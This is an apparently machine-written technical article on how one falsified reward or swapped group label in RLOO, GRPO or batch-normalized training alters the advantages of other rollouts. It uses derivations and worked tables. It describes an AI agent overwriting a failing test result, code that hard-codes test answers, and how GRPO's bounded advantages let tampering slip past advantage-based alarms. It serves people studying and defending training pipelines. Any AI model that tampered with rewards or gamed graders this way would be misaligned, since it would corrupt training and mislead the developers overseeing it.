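# Cross-rollout tampering through group-relative and batch-normalized advantages

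## How a rollout's reward becomes a model update

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a reward model, which is a second neural network trained on human preferences, or a program that checks a result, for instance by running tests on code. A rollout is one complete sampled answer, or one complete run of an agent that uses tools, and its score is called its reward.

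Most current methods compare a rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts, often ones the model produced for the same prompt, before passing the result to the optimizer. A false record for one rollout can therefore change what the model learns from another. Cross-rollout tampering means altering a record in a way that has this effect. The dependence between rollouts arises at one point in the training step, when the trainer converts rewards into advantages.

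### One training step

The order of events is much the same across methods. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, set it out for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method they introduced:

1. The trainer, which is the program that runs the procedure, draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. For each prompt the current model generates G rollouts by random sampling, so that the answers differ. These G rollouts form a group, and each is a sibling of the others.
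3. The grader scores every rollout.
4. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage is the number that multiplies a rollout's gradient: a positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more likely, a negative one less likely.
5. The trainer adds up the multiplied gradients, and the optimizer moves the weights a small distance along the sum.

Shao and colleagues trained their model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. They sampled 64 outputs per question and used a training batch size of 1,024, which is 16 questions at a time if the batch size counts outputs. They updated the model once after each round of sampling.

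The last two stages fit into one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ for the number of rollouts in the batch, $A_i$ for the advantage of rollout $i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ for the probability the model gives to answer $y_i$ after prompt $x_i$. Dividing by $N$ only changes the step size. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the same estimator as an average over timesteps, which in a language model are tokens (words or pieces of words). The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single advantage per answer multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

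Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains what each of the two factors does. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which a step makes the answer more likely. The advantage $A_i$ sets the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. The reward affects the update only through $A_i$.

### What a baseline is for

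The simplest advantage is the reward itself. This works on average but wastes samples. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to some prompt between 8 and 10. Each update then raises the probability of whichever answer the model sampled, even a poor one, and the model learns to prefer the better answers only over many samples.

A baseline is a reference value that the trainer subtracts from the reward, so that $A_i=r_i-b$. With a baseline of 9, answers that score 8 become less likely and answers that score 10 become more likely. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

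$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The benefit is lower variance, meaning that the update differs less from one random sample to the next.

### Four ways to compute the advantage

REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) is the plain policy gradient. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applies it to language models by treating the whole answer as a single action. Without a baseline, $A_i=r_i$. The paper also describes improving on this with little extra compute by setting the baseline $b$ to the average of all rewards seen so far in training. That average includes other rollouts' rewards, mostly from other prompts, but each one's share shrinks as training goes on.

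Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a learned value function $V$, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the text written so far. Schulman and colleagues build the advantage from one-step prediction errors:

$$\delta_t=r_t-V(s_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1}),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

where $s_t$ is the text up to token $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate leans on the value function. The trainer works backwards from the last token, after which $V$ and $A$ count as zero. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set to 1 and a single reward at the end of the answer, the advantage reduces to $r_i-V(s_t)$. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 1 gave the best reward. No other rollout's reward appears in the formula. Earlier rewards have shaped $V$ all the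 same, because the trainer fits the value function to them.

PPO also limits how far a batch can move the model. It often takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts, and it replaces the log-probability with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band (typically 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. On the first step the ratio is exactly 1 and the update is the policy gradient above. GRPO uses the same limit. In the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, the limit took effect less than 5% of the time on average, so it offers little protection against a wrong advantage.

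The value function is expensive, since it is usually a network about as large as the model in training. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does without it and uses the average reward of the siblings:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Ahmadian and colleagues take the estimator from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019). *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles. The average leaves out the rollout's own reward, so it meets the condition for an unbiased baseline.

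GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, the rollout itself included, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The subtraction alone barely distinguishes the two methods, because the RLOO advantage equals the distance from the group mean times a constant, $G/(G-1)$, as Lambert shows. The main difference is the division by the standard deviation, which varies from group to group. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a grader scores each reasoning step. That version computes the mean and standard deviation over all step rewards of all siblings, so a sibling with many steps affects them more than one with few.

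The table applies each formula to a group of four answers, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The running average of 0.4 and the value prediction of 0.3 are invented for the example.

| Method | Advantage | Other rollouts' rewards in the formula | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | $r_i$ | None | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, running average | $r_i-b$ | Yes, from the whole of training so far | 0.6 | −0.4 |
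| PPO | $r_i-V(s_t)$ | None directly; past rewards shaped $V$ | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| RLOO | $r_i$ minus the siblings' mean | Yes, every sibling's | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | $r_i$ minus the group mean, over the group's standard deviation | Yes, every sibling's, in both mean and deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 |

(The GRPO values use a standard deviation that divides by G. Some software divides by G − 1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

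In plain REINFORCE, a false reward for one rollout corrupts only that rollout's term in the gradient sum. In RLOO and GRPO, it also changes the multiplier on the term of every other rollout in the group, even though their own records are correct.

Many recipes add a KL penalty, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. PPO and RLOO recipes for language models subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Some trainers adjust $\beta$ between updates based on the measured divergence.

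### What training libraries do by default

Runs that use the same named method can compare different sets of rollouts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for its open-source TRL library, follows the formula of Shao and colleagues. In mid-2026 its defaults were eight rollouts per prompt and division by the group's standard deviation, though users can switch the division off or take the standard deviation over the whole batch. inclusionAI, in the documentation for its AReaL library, lists GRPO with a mean and standard deviation taken over the batch and says this reflects the original *DeepSeekMath* formulation, but the formula in that paper normalizes within each group. With batch statistics, a false reward affects the advantages of rollouts for unrelated prompts, whereas with group statistics it affects only those of rollouts for the same prompt. The AReaL documentation also lists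 PPO with a batch mean and standard deviation, so advantages in a PPO run with those settings also depend on other rollouts' rewards, regardless of the value function.

Other libraries leave the choice to the user. The GRPO settings in NVIDIA's NeMo RL include switches for a leave-one-out baseline and for reward normalization. The library verl uses PPO-style advantages unless the user selects GRPO, according to *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, its guide to an older release.

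By default, Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* in TRL generates two rollouts per prompt, the smallest group possible, so each rollout's baseline is the other's reward. Its KL coefficient is 0.05, and because the KL penalty is part of the reward, the other rollout's KL estimate also enters the baseline. The GRPO page sets the coefficient to zero, consistent with Lambert's observation that much of the recent work on reasoning models has dropped the penalty. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did use the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 and 16 outputs per question, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

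Rollouts can also affect each other through their length. According to Hugging Face's formula, the default GRPO loss in TRL sums the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens. A very long rollout therefore reduces the weight of every token in the group's other rollouts, even if no reward changes.

### The records that the trainer relies on

The trainer computes updates from stored numbers and labels, without measuring the quality of an answer directly. A change to any of three records can alter an update.

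The grader records the reward after the rollout ends, and the trainer reads it when it computes advantages. In an agent task, some time can pass between these two steps because the trainer may have to wait for the slowest rollout in the group.

The group label originates when the trainer draws a prompt and requests G rollouts for it. It links those rollouts until the trainer groups their rewards to calculate advantages. REINFORCE without a baseline and PPO's advantage formula don't use it. The label doesn't have to be an explicit identifier. TRL lets users supply their own function for generating rollouts, and according to the manual, that function must return the correct number of completions for each prompt, so the grouping can depend on code outside the trainer.

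A batch statistic summarizes many rollouts in one number. The trainer computes the mean and standard deviation of a batch's advantages and immediately uses them to whiten the advantages, rescaling them to mean zero and standard deviation one. The average KL divergence can also affect the next update. Where a controller adjusts $\beta$, it uses the measured divergence after one update to set the penalty for the next.

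Training programs also log such figures. TRL records the mean reward, its standard deviation over the full batch and, when $\beta$ is nonzero, the KL divergence. A false log entry misleads people watching the run, but it doesn't change any update unless the software reads the entry back.

### Tampering, reward noise and weak graders

Tampering means changing one of these records so that it no longer reflects what the developers meant to measure. Two other faults can put the same wrong number into the formula. Suppose the task is to write a sorting function and the grader runs ten tests.

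In one rollout, the function is correct, but the grader records 0 because the test machine is overloaded and the run times out. This is reward noise, an unintended error in the reward. A judge model also produces noise if it scores the same essay 6 one time and 8 the next.

In a second rollout, the function recognizes the ten test inputs and returns stored answers instead of sorting. The grader accurately records 1, because the function passed all ten tests. The model has exploited a weak grader, whose tests a function can pass without sorting.

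In a third rollout, the function fails and the grader records 0, but an agent with write access to the results file changes the 0 to a 1 before the trainer reads it. This is tampering because the test was sound and the grader ran it properly, but the agent falsified the record. Changing a group label is a purer case, since every reward can be correct while the trainer compares the wrong rollouts.

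In all these cases, a 1 in place of a 0 shifts the siblings' baseline by the same amount, so the arithmetic for a single wrong reward applies to each. Findings about whole training runs carry over less well, because random errors fall on good and bad rollouts alike and partly average out, whereas someone who tampers can choose the rollout, the direction and the moment. One such finding, reported by Ahmadian and colleagues, is that RLOO withstands noise better than RAFT, a method that trains only on the best-ranked of several samples.

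The remedies differ too. Rerunning the original grader on the saved answer exposes the overwritten score and usually the timeout, but the function with hard-coded answers will pass again, and only better tests will catch it. An agent that edits the test file before the grader runs falls between the categories. The score is accurate for the edited test but not for the test the developers wrote, and a rerun with a clean copy of the file would reveal the difference.

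## How one altered reward changes the other advantages in its group

RLOO and GRPO compute every advantage in a group from the same few rewards, so altering one recorded reward changes every advantage. If the recorded reward $r_j$ of one rollout changes and the other G − 1 recorded rewards stay correct, the formulas determine how much the advantage $A_i$ of each other rollout changes.

### Sensitivity to a small change

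The sensitivity of $A_i$ to $r_j$ is the amount $A_i$ moves per unit of change in $r_j$, for a very small change. In calculus it is a partial derivative. For RLOO it is

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial r_j}=-\frac{1}{G-1}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The altered reward is one of the G − 1 rewards averaged in each sibling's baseline. Raising it by 1 raises that baseline by 1/(G − 1) and lowers the sibling's advantage by the same amount. The altered rollout's advantage rises by 1, because its baseline excludes its own reward.

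One variant of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2025 under the name Dr. GRPO, which also drops GRPO's length normalization, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes. The mean covers all G rewards, so the sensitivity is slightly smaller:

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial r_j}=-\frac{1}{G}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

RLOO and Dr. GRPO are both linear in the rewards, so these figures are exact for a change of any size. Altering one reward also shifts every sibling's advantage by the same amount, so the difference in advantage between two untouched siblings stays the same. Training uses this difference, called their contrast, to determine which of the two was better.

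Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, which also depends on $r_j$. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting forged images and video, derives how the two group statistics respond:

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial r_j}=\frac{1}{G},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial r_j}=\frac{A_j}{G}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group mean. Applying the quotient rule to $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$ gives

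$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial r_j}=-\frac{1}{Gs}-\frac{A_iA_j}{Gs}=-\frac{1+A_iA_j}{Gs}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The first term comes from the mean and is the Dr. GRPO effect, −1/G, divided by the standard deviation $s$. If the group's rewards are close together, $s$ is small, so a slight change in one recorded reward changes the siblings' advantages a lot. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, even without tampering, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies tiny reward differences into advantages of order one. When the rewards came from a reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the trained model's answers.

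The second term comes from the change in the spread $s$. If rollout $j$ is above the mean, raising its reward moves it further from the others, so $s$ grows and all advantages shrink towards zero. If rollout $j$ is below the mean, raising its reward moves it closer to the others, so $s$ shrinks and all advantages grow in size. For a sibling on the same side of the mean as $j$, this effect adds to the first term, and the sibling's advantage falls further. For a sibling on the opposite side, it opposes the first term and can outweigh it.

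Four answers with rewards 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 have GRPO advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If someone raises the top reward to 1.1, the advantages of the two middle answers fall to −0.06, but that of the worst answer rises to −1.35. Training then discourages the worst answer a little less because the best answer's reward was falsified. In RLOO and Dr. GRPO, raising one answer's reward can only lower the other answers' advantages.

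The altered rollout's own sensitivity is $(G-1-A_j^2)/(Gs)$. *OmniVL-Guard* keeps this term in its main analysis and drops the sibling terms because each is smaller by a factor of about 1/G. That suits its purpose of studying how a better answer strengthens its own update. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the G − 1 sibling terms together exactly cancel the altered rollout's own term, and any advantage a rollout gains from a false record is matched by an equal total loss among its siblings.

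### Pass/fail groups

In many runs the grader gives only 0 or 1. GRPO advantages then depend on a single quantity, the share $p$ of the group that the grader records as successes:

$$A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

$A^{+}$ is the advantage of every success and $A^{-}$ that of every failure. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives both from the mean of the zeros and ones, which is $p$, and their variance, which is $p(1-p)$. A success is $1-p$ above the mean and a failure is $p$ below it, and dividing these distances by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives the two expressions. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, get the same result with rewards of +1 and −1, since standardizing removes the scale. They point out that the advantage doesn't depend on the content of an answer. A lucky guess and a careful derivation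 get the same advantage if both pass, and so does a false success.

The table lists every possible group of eight. Its GRPO values use a standard deviation that divides by G.

| Recorded successes | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | GRPO: contrast | RLOO: each success | RLOO: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.646 | −0.378 | 3.024 | 1 | −0.143 |
| 2 | 1.732 | −0.577 | 2.309 | 0.857 | −0.286 |
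| 3 | 1.291 | −0.775 | 2.066 | 0.714 | −0.429 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.571 | −0.571 |
| 5 | 0.775 | −1.291 | 2.066 | 0.429 | −0.714 |
| 6 | 0.577 | −1.732 | 2.309 | 0.286 | −0.857 |
| 7 | 0.378 | −2.646 | 3.024 | 0.143 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |

The contrast column gives the difference in advantage between a success and a failure, which in RLOO is 1.143 for every mixed group. One false success moves the whole group down a row, and one erased success moves it up a row.

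### One false success in a group of eight

If one answer out of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer's reward is 0.875 above the mean, so its GRPO advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.646. Each incorrect answer's reward is 0.125 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.378.

If one of the failures is recorded as a success, the mean reward rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The true success's advantage falls to 0.75/0.433 = 1.732, about a third less than before. The advantages of the six remaining failures go from −0.378 to −0.577, so training discourages each of them about 50% more strongly. The false success's advantage rises from −0.378 to 1.732, the same as the true success's.

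In RLOO, the true success's advantage falls from 1 to 0.857, and that of each of the six failures falls from −0.143 to −0.286. Each sibling loses exactly 1/7, as the sensitivity formula predicts. The false success's advantage rises from −0.143 to 0.857, again equal to that of the true success.

The sample code in Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 4*, divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The true success's advantage then falls from 2.475 to 1.620, the same proportional drop as when dividing by G.

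The false record also raises the sum of the positive advantages in the GRPO group from 2.646, all of it on the correct answer, to 3.464, half of it on a failed answer. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, show that this sum governs the size of the group's gradient if the higher-scoring answers all pull the model in roughly one direction and the lower-scoring answers in another. The sum is largest when half the group succeeds, so a false success in a group with few successes tends to increase the group's share of the batch update. The assumption about direction is weaker in this case, however, because the higher-scoring answers now include a failed one, which may not resemble the others.

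In a larger group, a false success reduces the other rollouts' advantages less under RLOO, but the larger size hardly helps a lone true success under GRPO. Shao and colleagues used 64 rollouts per group for *DeepSeekMath*. At that size, one false success lowers the true success's advantage by 1.6% under RLOO and by 30% under GRPO, from 7.94 to 5.57. The false success doubles the number of recorded successes from one to two whatever the group size, and $A^{+}$ is close to $1/\sqrt p$ when successes are rare, so the GRPO loss settles near 29% as the group grows.

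### Why the sensitivity formula misses the damage

In any pass/fail group, $A^{+}A^{-}=-1$, so the term $1+A_iA_j$ in the sensitivity formula is zero whenever one rollout is a success and the other a failure. By this formula, raising a failure's reward should not change the true success's advantage, yet in this group that advantage fell by a third.

Both results are correct because they describe changes of different sizes. If one failure's reward rises by a small amount $\delta$, the mean rises by $\delta/8$, which reduces the success's distance from the mean by a fraction $\delta/7$. The standard deviation shrinks by the same fraction because the altered reward is now closer to the mean, so the success's advantage does not change. The other failures' advantages fall by a total equal to the altered rollout's gain.

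The standard deviation shrinks only until the altered reward reaches 1/7, the average of the other seven rewards. Beyond that point, the standard deviation grows while the mean keeps rising, and both changes reduce the successful rollout's advantage.

| Altered reward | True success | Altered failure | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.646 | −0.378 | −0.378 |
| 0.1 | 2.633 | −0.114 | −0.420 |
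| 0.5 | 2.335 | 0.898 | −0.539 |
| 1 | 1.732 | 1.732 | −0.577 |

The advantages of the other failures fall mostly in the first half of the change, while the true success's advantage falls mostly in the second half. Extending the initial slope to a full flip would predict no change for the success and a change of −0.81 for each failure. A pass/fail record can only flip completely, so the effect should be read from the table of recorded successes. The sensitivity formula is useful for graded rewards, where small errors are possible.

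The same nonlinearity complicates other work on wrong rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how large a change in a reward model an advantage can withstand. It gives an exact formula for Dr. GRPO but only a first-order approximation for standard GRPO, because the exact derivation fails when advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

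### A signal from a group of failures

A false success changes the direction of training most when no answer in the group succeeded. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, and RLOO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The GRPO formula becomes 0/0, which Lambert lists among the common silent bugs because it can fill the advantages with invalid values. His sample code prevents this by adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which again makes every advantage zero. The group's rewards then add nothing to the gradient, though Xin (2026) notes in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that a KL penalty still acts if the loss includes one.

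When all eight answers in a group are equally wrong, recording one as a success gives every rollout a nonzero advantage. In GRPO, the falsely recorded answer gets 2.646 and the other seven get −0.378 each. In RLOO, the figures are 1 and −0.143. The update therefore makes the falsely recorded answer more likely and the others less likely. The false success receives all of the positive advantage here, whereas in the earlier group it shared that advantage with a correct answer.

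The size of the false reward barely matters in GRPO. Suppose the altered reward is 0.01 instead of 1, perhaps as partial credit. The standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion as the rewards, so the advantages are still 2.646 and −0.378 (2.57 and −0.37 with Lambert's constant). In RLOO, the same reward produces advantages of only 0.01 and −0.0014.

Groups without a success are common on hard prompts. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group contains both outcomes with probability

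$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With eight rollouts and a 5% success rate, 66% of groups contain no success. At 1%, 92% contain none.

Xin, an independent researcher, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and scored them with four automatic checkers. Depending on the checker, all eight rewards were identical in 65% to 67% of the groups. The average reward was only about 0.25, so at most about a quarter of all groups can have been complete successes, and at least 38% must have been complete failures. A stronger model would have fewer complete failures on the same problems.

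Some training methods discard prompts whose answers all succeed or all fail. DAPO, for example, samples extra prompts and then applies this filter. One false success is enough to keep a group that would otherwise be discarded as all failures. It can also lead to more sampling. The method of Kim and colleagues first generates a few pilot rollouts per prompt and postpones prompts with a success rate below 0.125. In their smallest setting the pilot has eight rollouts, so one false success puts a prompt with no real successes exactly at the threshold, and the prompt receives eight more rollouts. If those fail too, the false success has 15 failed siblings and its GRPO advantage rises to 3.87.

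The reverse case is an all-success group in which one success is recorded as a failure. The rollout with the false failure gets an advantage of −2.646, and the seven others get 0.378 each. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes a deliberate version, in which the trainer adds artificial zero-reward samples to a group of correct answers so that the group produces a signal again. The more zeros it adds, the larger the advantage of each correct answer. The paper warns that a larger advantage does not improve performance.

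### A group that loses its only success

The opposite change removes a signal that should exist. If the grader's 1 for the only correct answer becomes a 0, that answer's advantage drops from 2.646 to zero, and the advantages of the seven failures rise from −0.378 to zero. Under RLOO, the correct answer's advantage also drops to zero, from 1. The group then looks like one in which every answer failed, so a DAPO-style filter discards it.

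Hard prompts are the most exposed to this loss because their mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, usually have only one success. At a 1% success rate, 97% of mixed groups of eight have exactly one correct answer, and at 5%, 83% do. Nearly everything the model could learn from these prompts therefore depends on one record per group. GRPO also gives these lone successes its largest advantages. Wang and colleagues calculate that a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1.

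### Graded rewards

In a pass/fail group, altering one rollout's reward can weaken or strengthen an unaltered rollout's advantage but cannot reverse its sign, because a success is never below the group mean and a failure is never above it. With graded rewards, the sign can reverse, because the mean can move past the unaltered rollout's reward.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their GRPO advantages are −1.52, −0.17, 0.51 and 1.18, so training favours the last two. If the worst answer's recorded reward is then changed from 0.2 to 1, the group mean rises from 0.425 to 0.625, which is above the other three rewards. Those three answers now have advantages of −0.99, −0.55 and −0.11, while the altered one has 1.65. Training therefore makes the best answer, which scored 0.6, less likely. Its advantage also turns negative under RLOO, falling from 0.233 to −0.033.

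In GRPO, the gap between the advantages of the answers with rewards 0.4 and 0.6 also shrinks, from 1.35 to 0.88, because the standard deviation has grown. In RLOO, the gap stays at 0.267.

### The limit for rewards without bounds

A reward model's score may have no upper or lower limit. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove what happens to GRPO advantages as a single altered reward grows. If someone adds $\Delta$ to $r_j$ and $|\Delta|$ increases without limit,

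$$A_j\to \operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\sqrt{G-1},\qquad A_i\to-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)}{\sqrt{G-1}}\quad(i\neq j)$$

The altered rollout approaches a fixed ceiling, and all its siblings approach one common value on the other side of zero.

The proof begins with the mean, which moves by $\Delta/G$. Write $d_i=r_i-\bar r$ for each rollout's original distance from the mean. After the change, the altered rollout's distance is $d_j+\Delta(G-1)/G$ and each sibling's is $d_i-\Delta/G$. Squaring these distances, averaging them and using the fact that the original distances add up to zero gives the new variance:

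$$s_\Delta^2=s^2+\frac{2\Delta\,d_j}{G}+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\Delta^2$$

This equation is exact for a change of any size. The middle term is negative when a reward below the mean rises, so the standard deviation can shrink at first. For a large change, the last term dominates and $s_\Delta$ approaches $|\Delta|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The altered rollout's distance from the mean approaches $\Delta(G-1)/G$, and dividing it by $s_\Delta$ gives an advantage that approaches $\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\sqrt{G-1}$. Each sibling's distance approaches $-\Delta/G$, so its advantage approaches $-\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)/\sqrt{G-1}$.

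The contrast between two untouched siblings $i$ and $k$ follows directly. The mean cancels from their difference, so

$$A_i-A_k=\frac{r_i-r_k}{s_\Delta}\to 0$$

Their rewards have not changed, but the denominator grows without limit. Training loses the information about which of them was better.

The value $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also an upper bound on the absolute value of any GRPO advantage, whatever the rewards. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value among the advantages. The advantages sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ have a sum with absolute value $M$, and their squares sum to at least $M^2/(G-1)$. The squares of all $G$ advantages sum to at most $G$. Hence $M^2+M^2/(G-1)\le G$, which simplifies to $M\le\sqrt{G-1}$.

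The advantages approach their limit quickly. The next table shows this for eight answers with rewards from 1 to 8, as the lowest reward is replaced with larger and larger numbers.

| Recorded reward of the worst answer | Its advantage | Sibling with reward 8 | Sibling with reward 2 | Contrast between these siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −1.528 | 1.528 | −1.091 | 2.619 |
| 10 | 1.752 | 0.951 | −1.452 | 2.403 |
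| 20 | 2.476 | 0.212 | −0.919 | 1.132 |
| 100 | 2.641 | −0.282 | −0.473 | 0.191 |
| 1,000 | 2.646 | −0.369 | −0.387 | 0.018 |

When the altered reward is 1,000, training discourages the best answer almost as strongly as the second-worst. The advantages are nearly the same as if one answer had passed and the other seven had failed.

"Large" here means relative to the spread inside one group, which can be narrow. Li, Tian and colleagues saved the reward-model scores from a mathematics run with 16 answers per prompt, and later altered some of them to test a more robust estimator. The standard deviation was 1.165 over all the scores but about 0.165 inside a typical group. By the variance formula, adding 1.165 to a score at the mean of such a group would about double the group's standard deviation and halve the differences between the other answers' advantages.

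A large negative reward does the reverse and gives every sibling nearly the same positive advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* how a well-meant penalty can have this effect. They trained a model on number puzzles with a weak check that it could pass by cheating. A solution that passes gets 1.2 and an ordinary failure gets 0.2. One of the designs they examine applies a stronger check to a random 28% of the passing answers and gives each cheat it catches −5.94, which was chosen to make up for the cheats it does not check.

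In a group of eight with four cheats and four ordinary failures, the cheats get 0.94 each and the failures −0.94 if there is no stronger check. If the stronger check catches one cheat, that rollout falls to −2.42. The other three cheats still get 0.59, and the ordinary failures rise to 0.17, so training now encourages them. The cheats' advantages add up to slightly more than zero when averaged over the random choice of which answers to check. Checking all four cheats and giving each the intended penalty of −0.8 would make the total clearly negative. Li, Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the ceiling, because the size of the penalty hardly affects the advantage of the rollout that receives it, while every sibling gains.

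### How bounded advantages hide the damage

A ceiling on advantages limits the altered rollout's weight in the update, however large the false reward. It does not preserve the differences between the other rollouts' advantages, and it prevents the extremely large advantages that could have been a warning sign of tampering.

Whenever the rewards in a group differ, GRPO advantages have mean zero and standard deviation one, both before and after an alteration, apart from the effect of any small added constant. In the table above, a recorded reward of 1,000 gives its rollout an advantage of 2.646, the same as a legitimate lone success in a pass/fail group of eight. A developer who watches only the average, spread or maximum of the advantages therefore has no reason to suspect a problem. An alarm for advantages above some threshold would also miss the alteration, unless the threshold were low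 enough to flag legitimate lone successes too.

Like PPO, GRPO limits probability ratios, but this limit does not correct for the alteration either, because it does not change the advantage itself, as Wang and colleagues point out.

RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the damage is easier to see. The recorded reward of 1,000 gives its rollout an advantage of 995 and the siblings advantages between −139 and −146. The difference between the best and the second-worst answer is still 6.86, but the large shift shared by the siblings dominates the update. If the trainer then scales the whole gradient down to a maximum size, that difference shrinks with it.

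An altered reward that is hidden in the GRPO advantages can still be visible in the raw rewards. In the same example, the group's mean reward jumps from 4.5 to 129 and its standard deviation from 2.3 to 329, which would stand out in a log of rewards for each group. An altered pass/fail reward would not stand out this way, because a false 1 looks the same as a real one.

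## How group membership changes an update when no reward is altered

An advantage can be wrong even when every reward is correct, because the trainer compared the answer with the wrong siblings or too few of them.

### Two exchanged labels

Take two groups of eight answers, each marked pass or fail. The first prompt is hard, and one answer passes. The second is easy, and seven pass. Now suppose that a failure from the hard prompt and a success from the easy prompt exchange group labels. Each group still has eight members and every reward is still correct, but the hard prompt's group now contains two successes and the easy prompt's group six. All sixteen advantages change:

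| Rollout | GRPO before | GRPO after | RLOO before | RLOO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success that moves to the hard group | 0.378 | 1.732 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| Failure that moves to the easy group | −0.378 | −1.732 | −0.143 | −0.857 |
| Success that was already in the hard group | 2.646 | 1.732 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Each of the six failures left in the hard group | −0.378 | −0.577 | −0.143 | −0.286 |
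| Each of the six successes left in the easy group | 0.378 | 0.577 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Failure that was already in the easy group | −2.646 | −1.732 | −1 | −0.857 |

The group label only determines which rewards go into the baseline. The gradient of the moved success still makes that answer more likely after its own easy prompt, which the model already handles well, but GRPO now gives that gradient 4.6 times as much weight. The one correct answer to the hard prompt gets a third less weight. The moved failure was a common one for its hard prompt, but training now discourages it as if it were a rare failure on an easy prompt.

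The damage depends on which two rollouts are swapped between the groups. Swapping the hard prompt's only success with one of the easy prompt's successes leaves the rewards in each group unchanged, so the other rollouts keep their advantages. The two swapped rollouts exchange advantages, and the hard prompt's success drops from 2.646 to 0.378. Swapping the hard prompt's only success with the easy prompt's only failure leaves one group with eight failures and the other with eight successes. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on either prompt.

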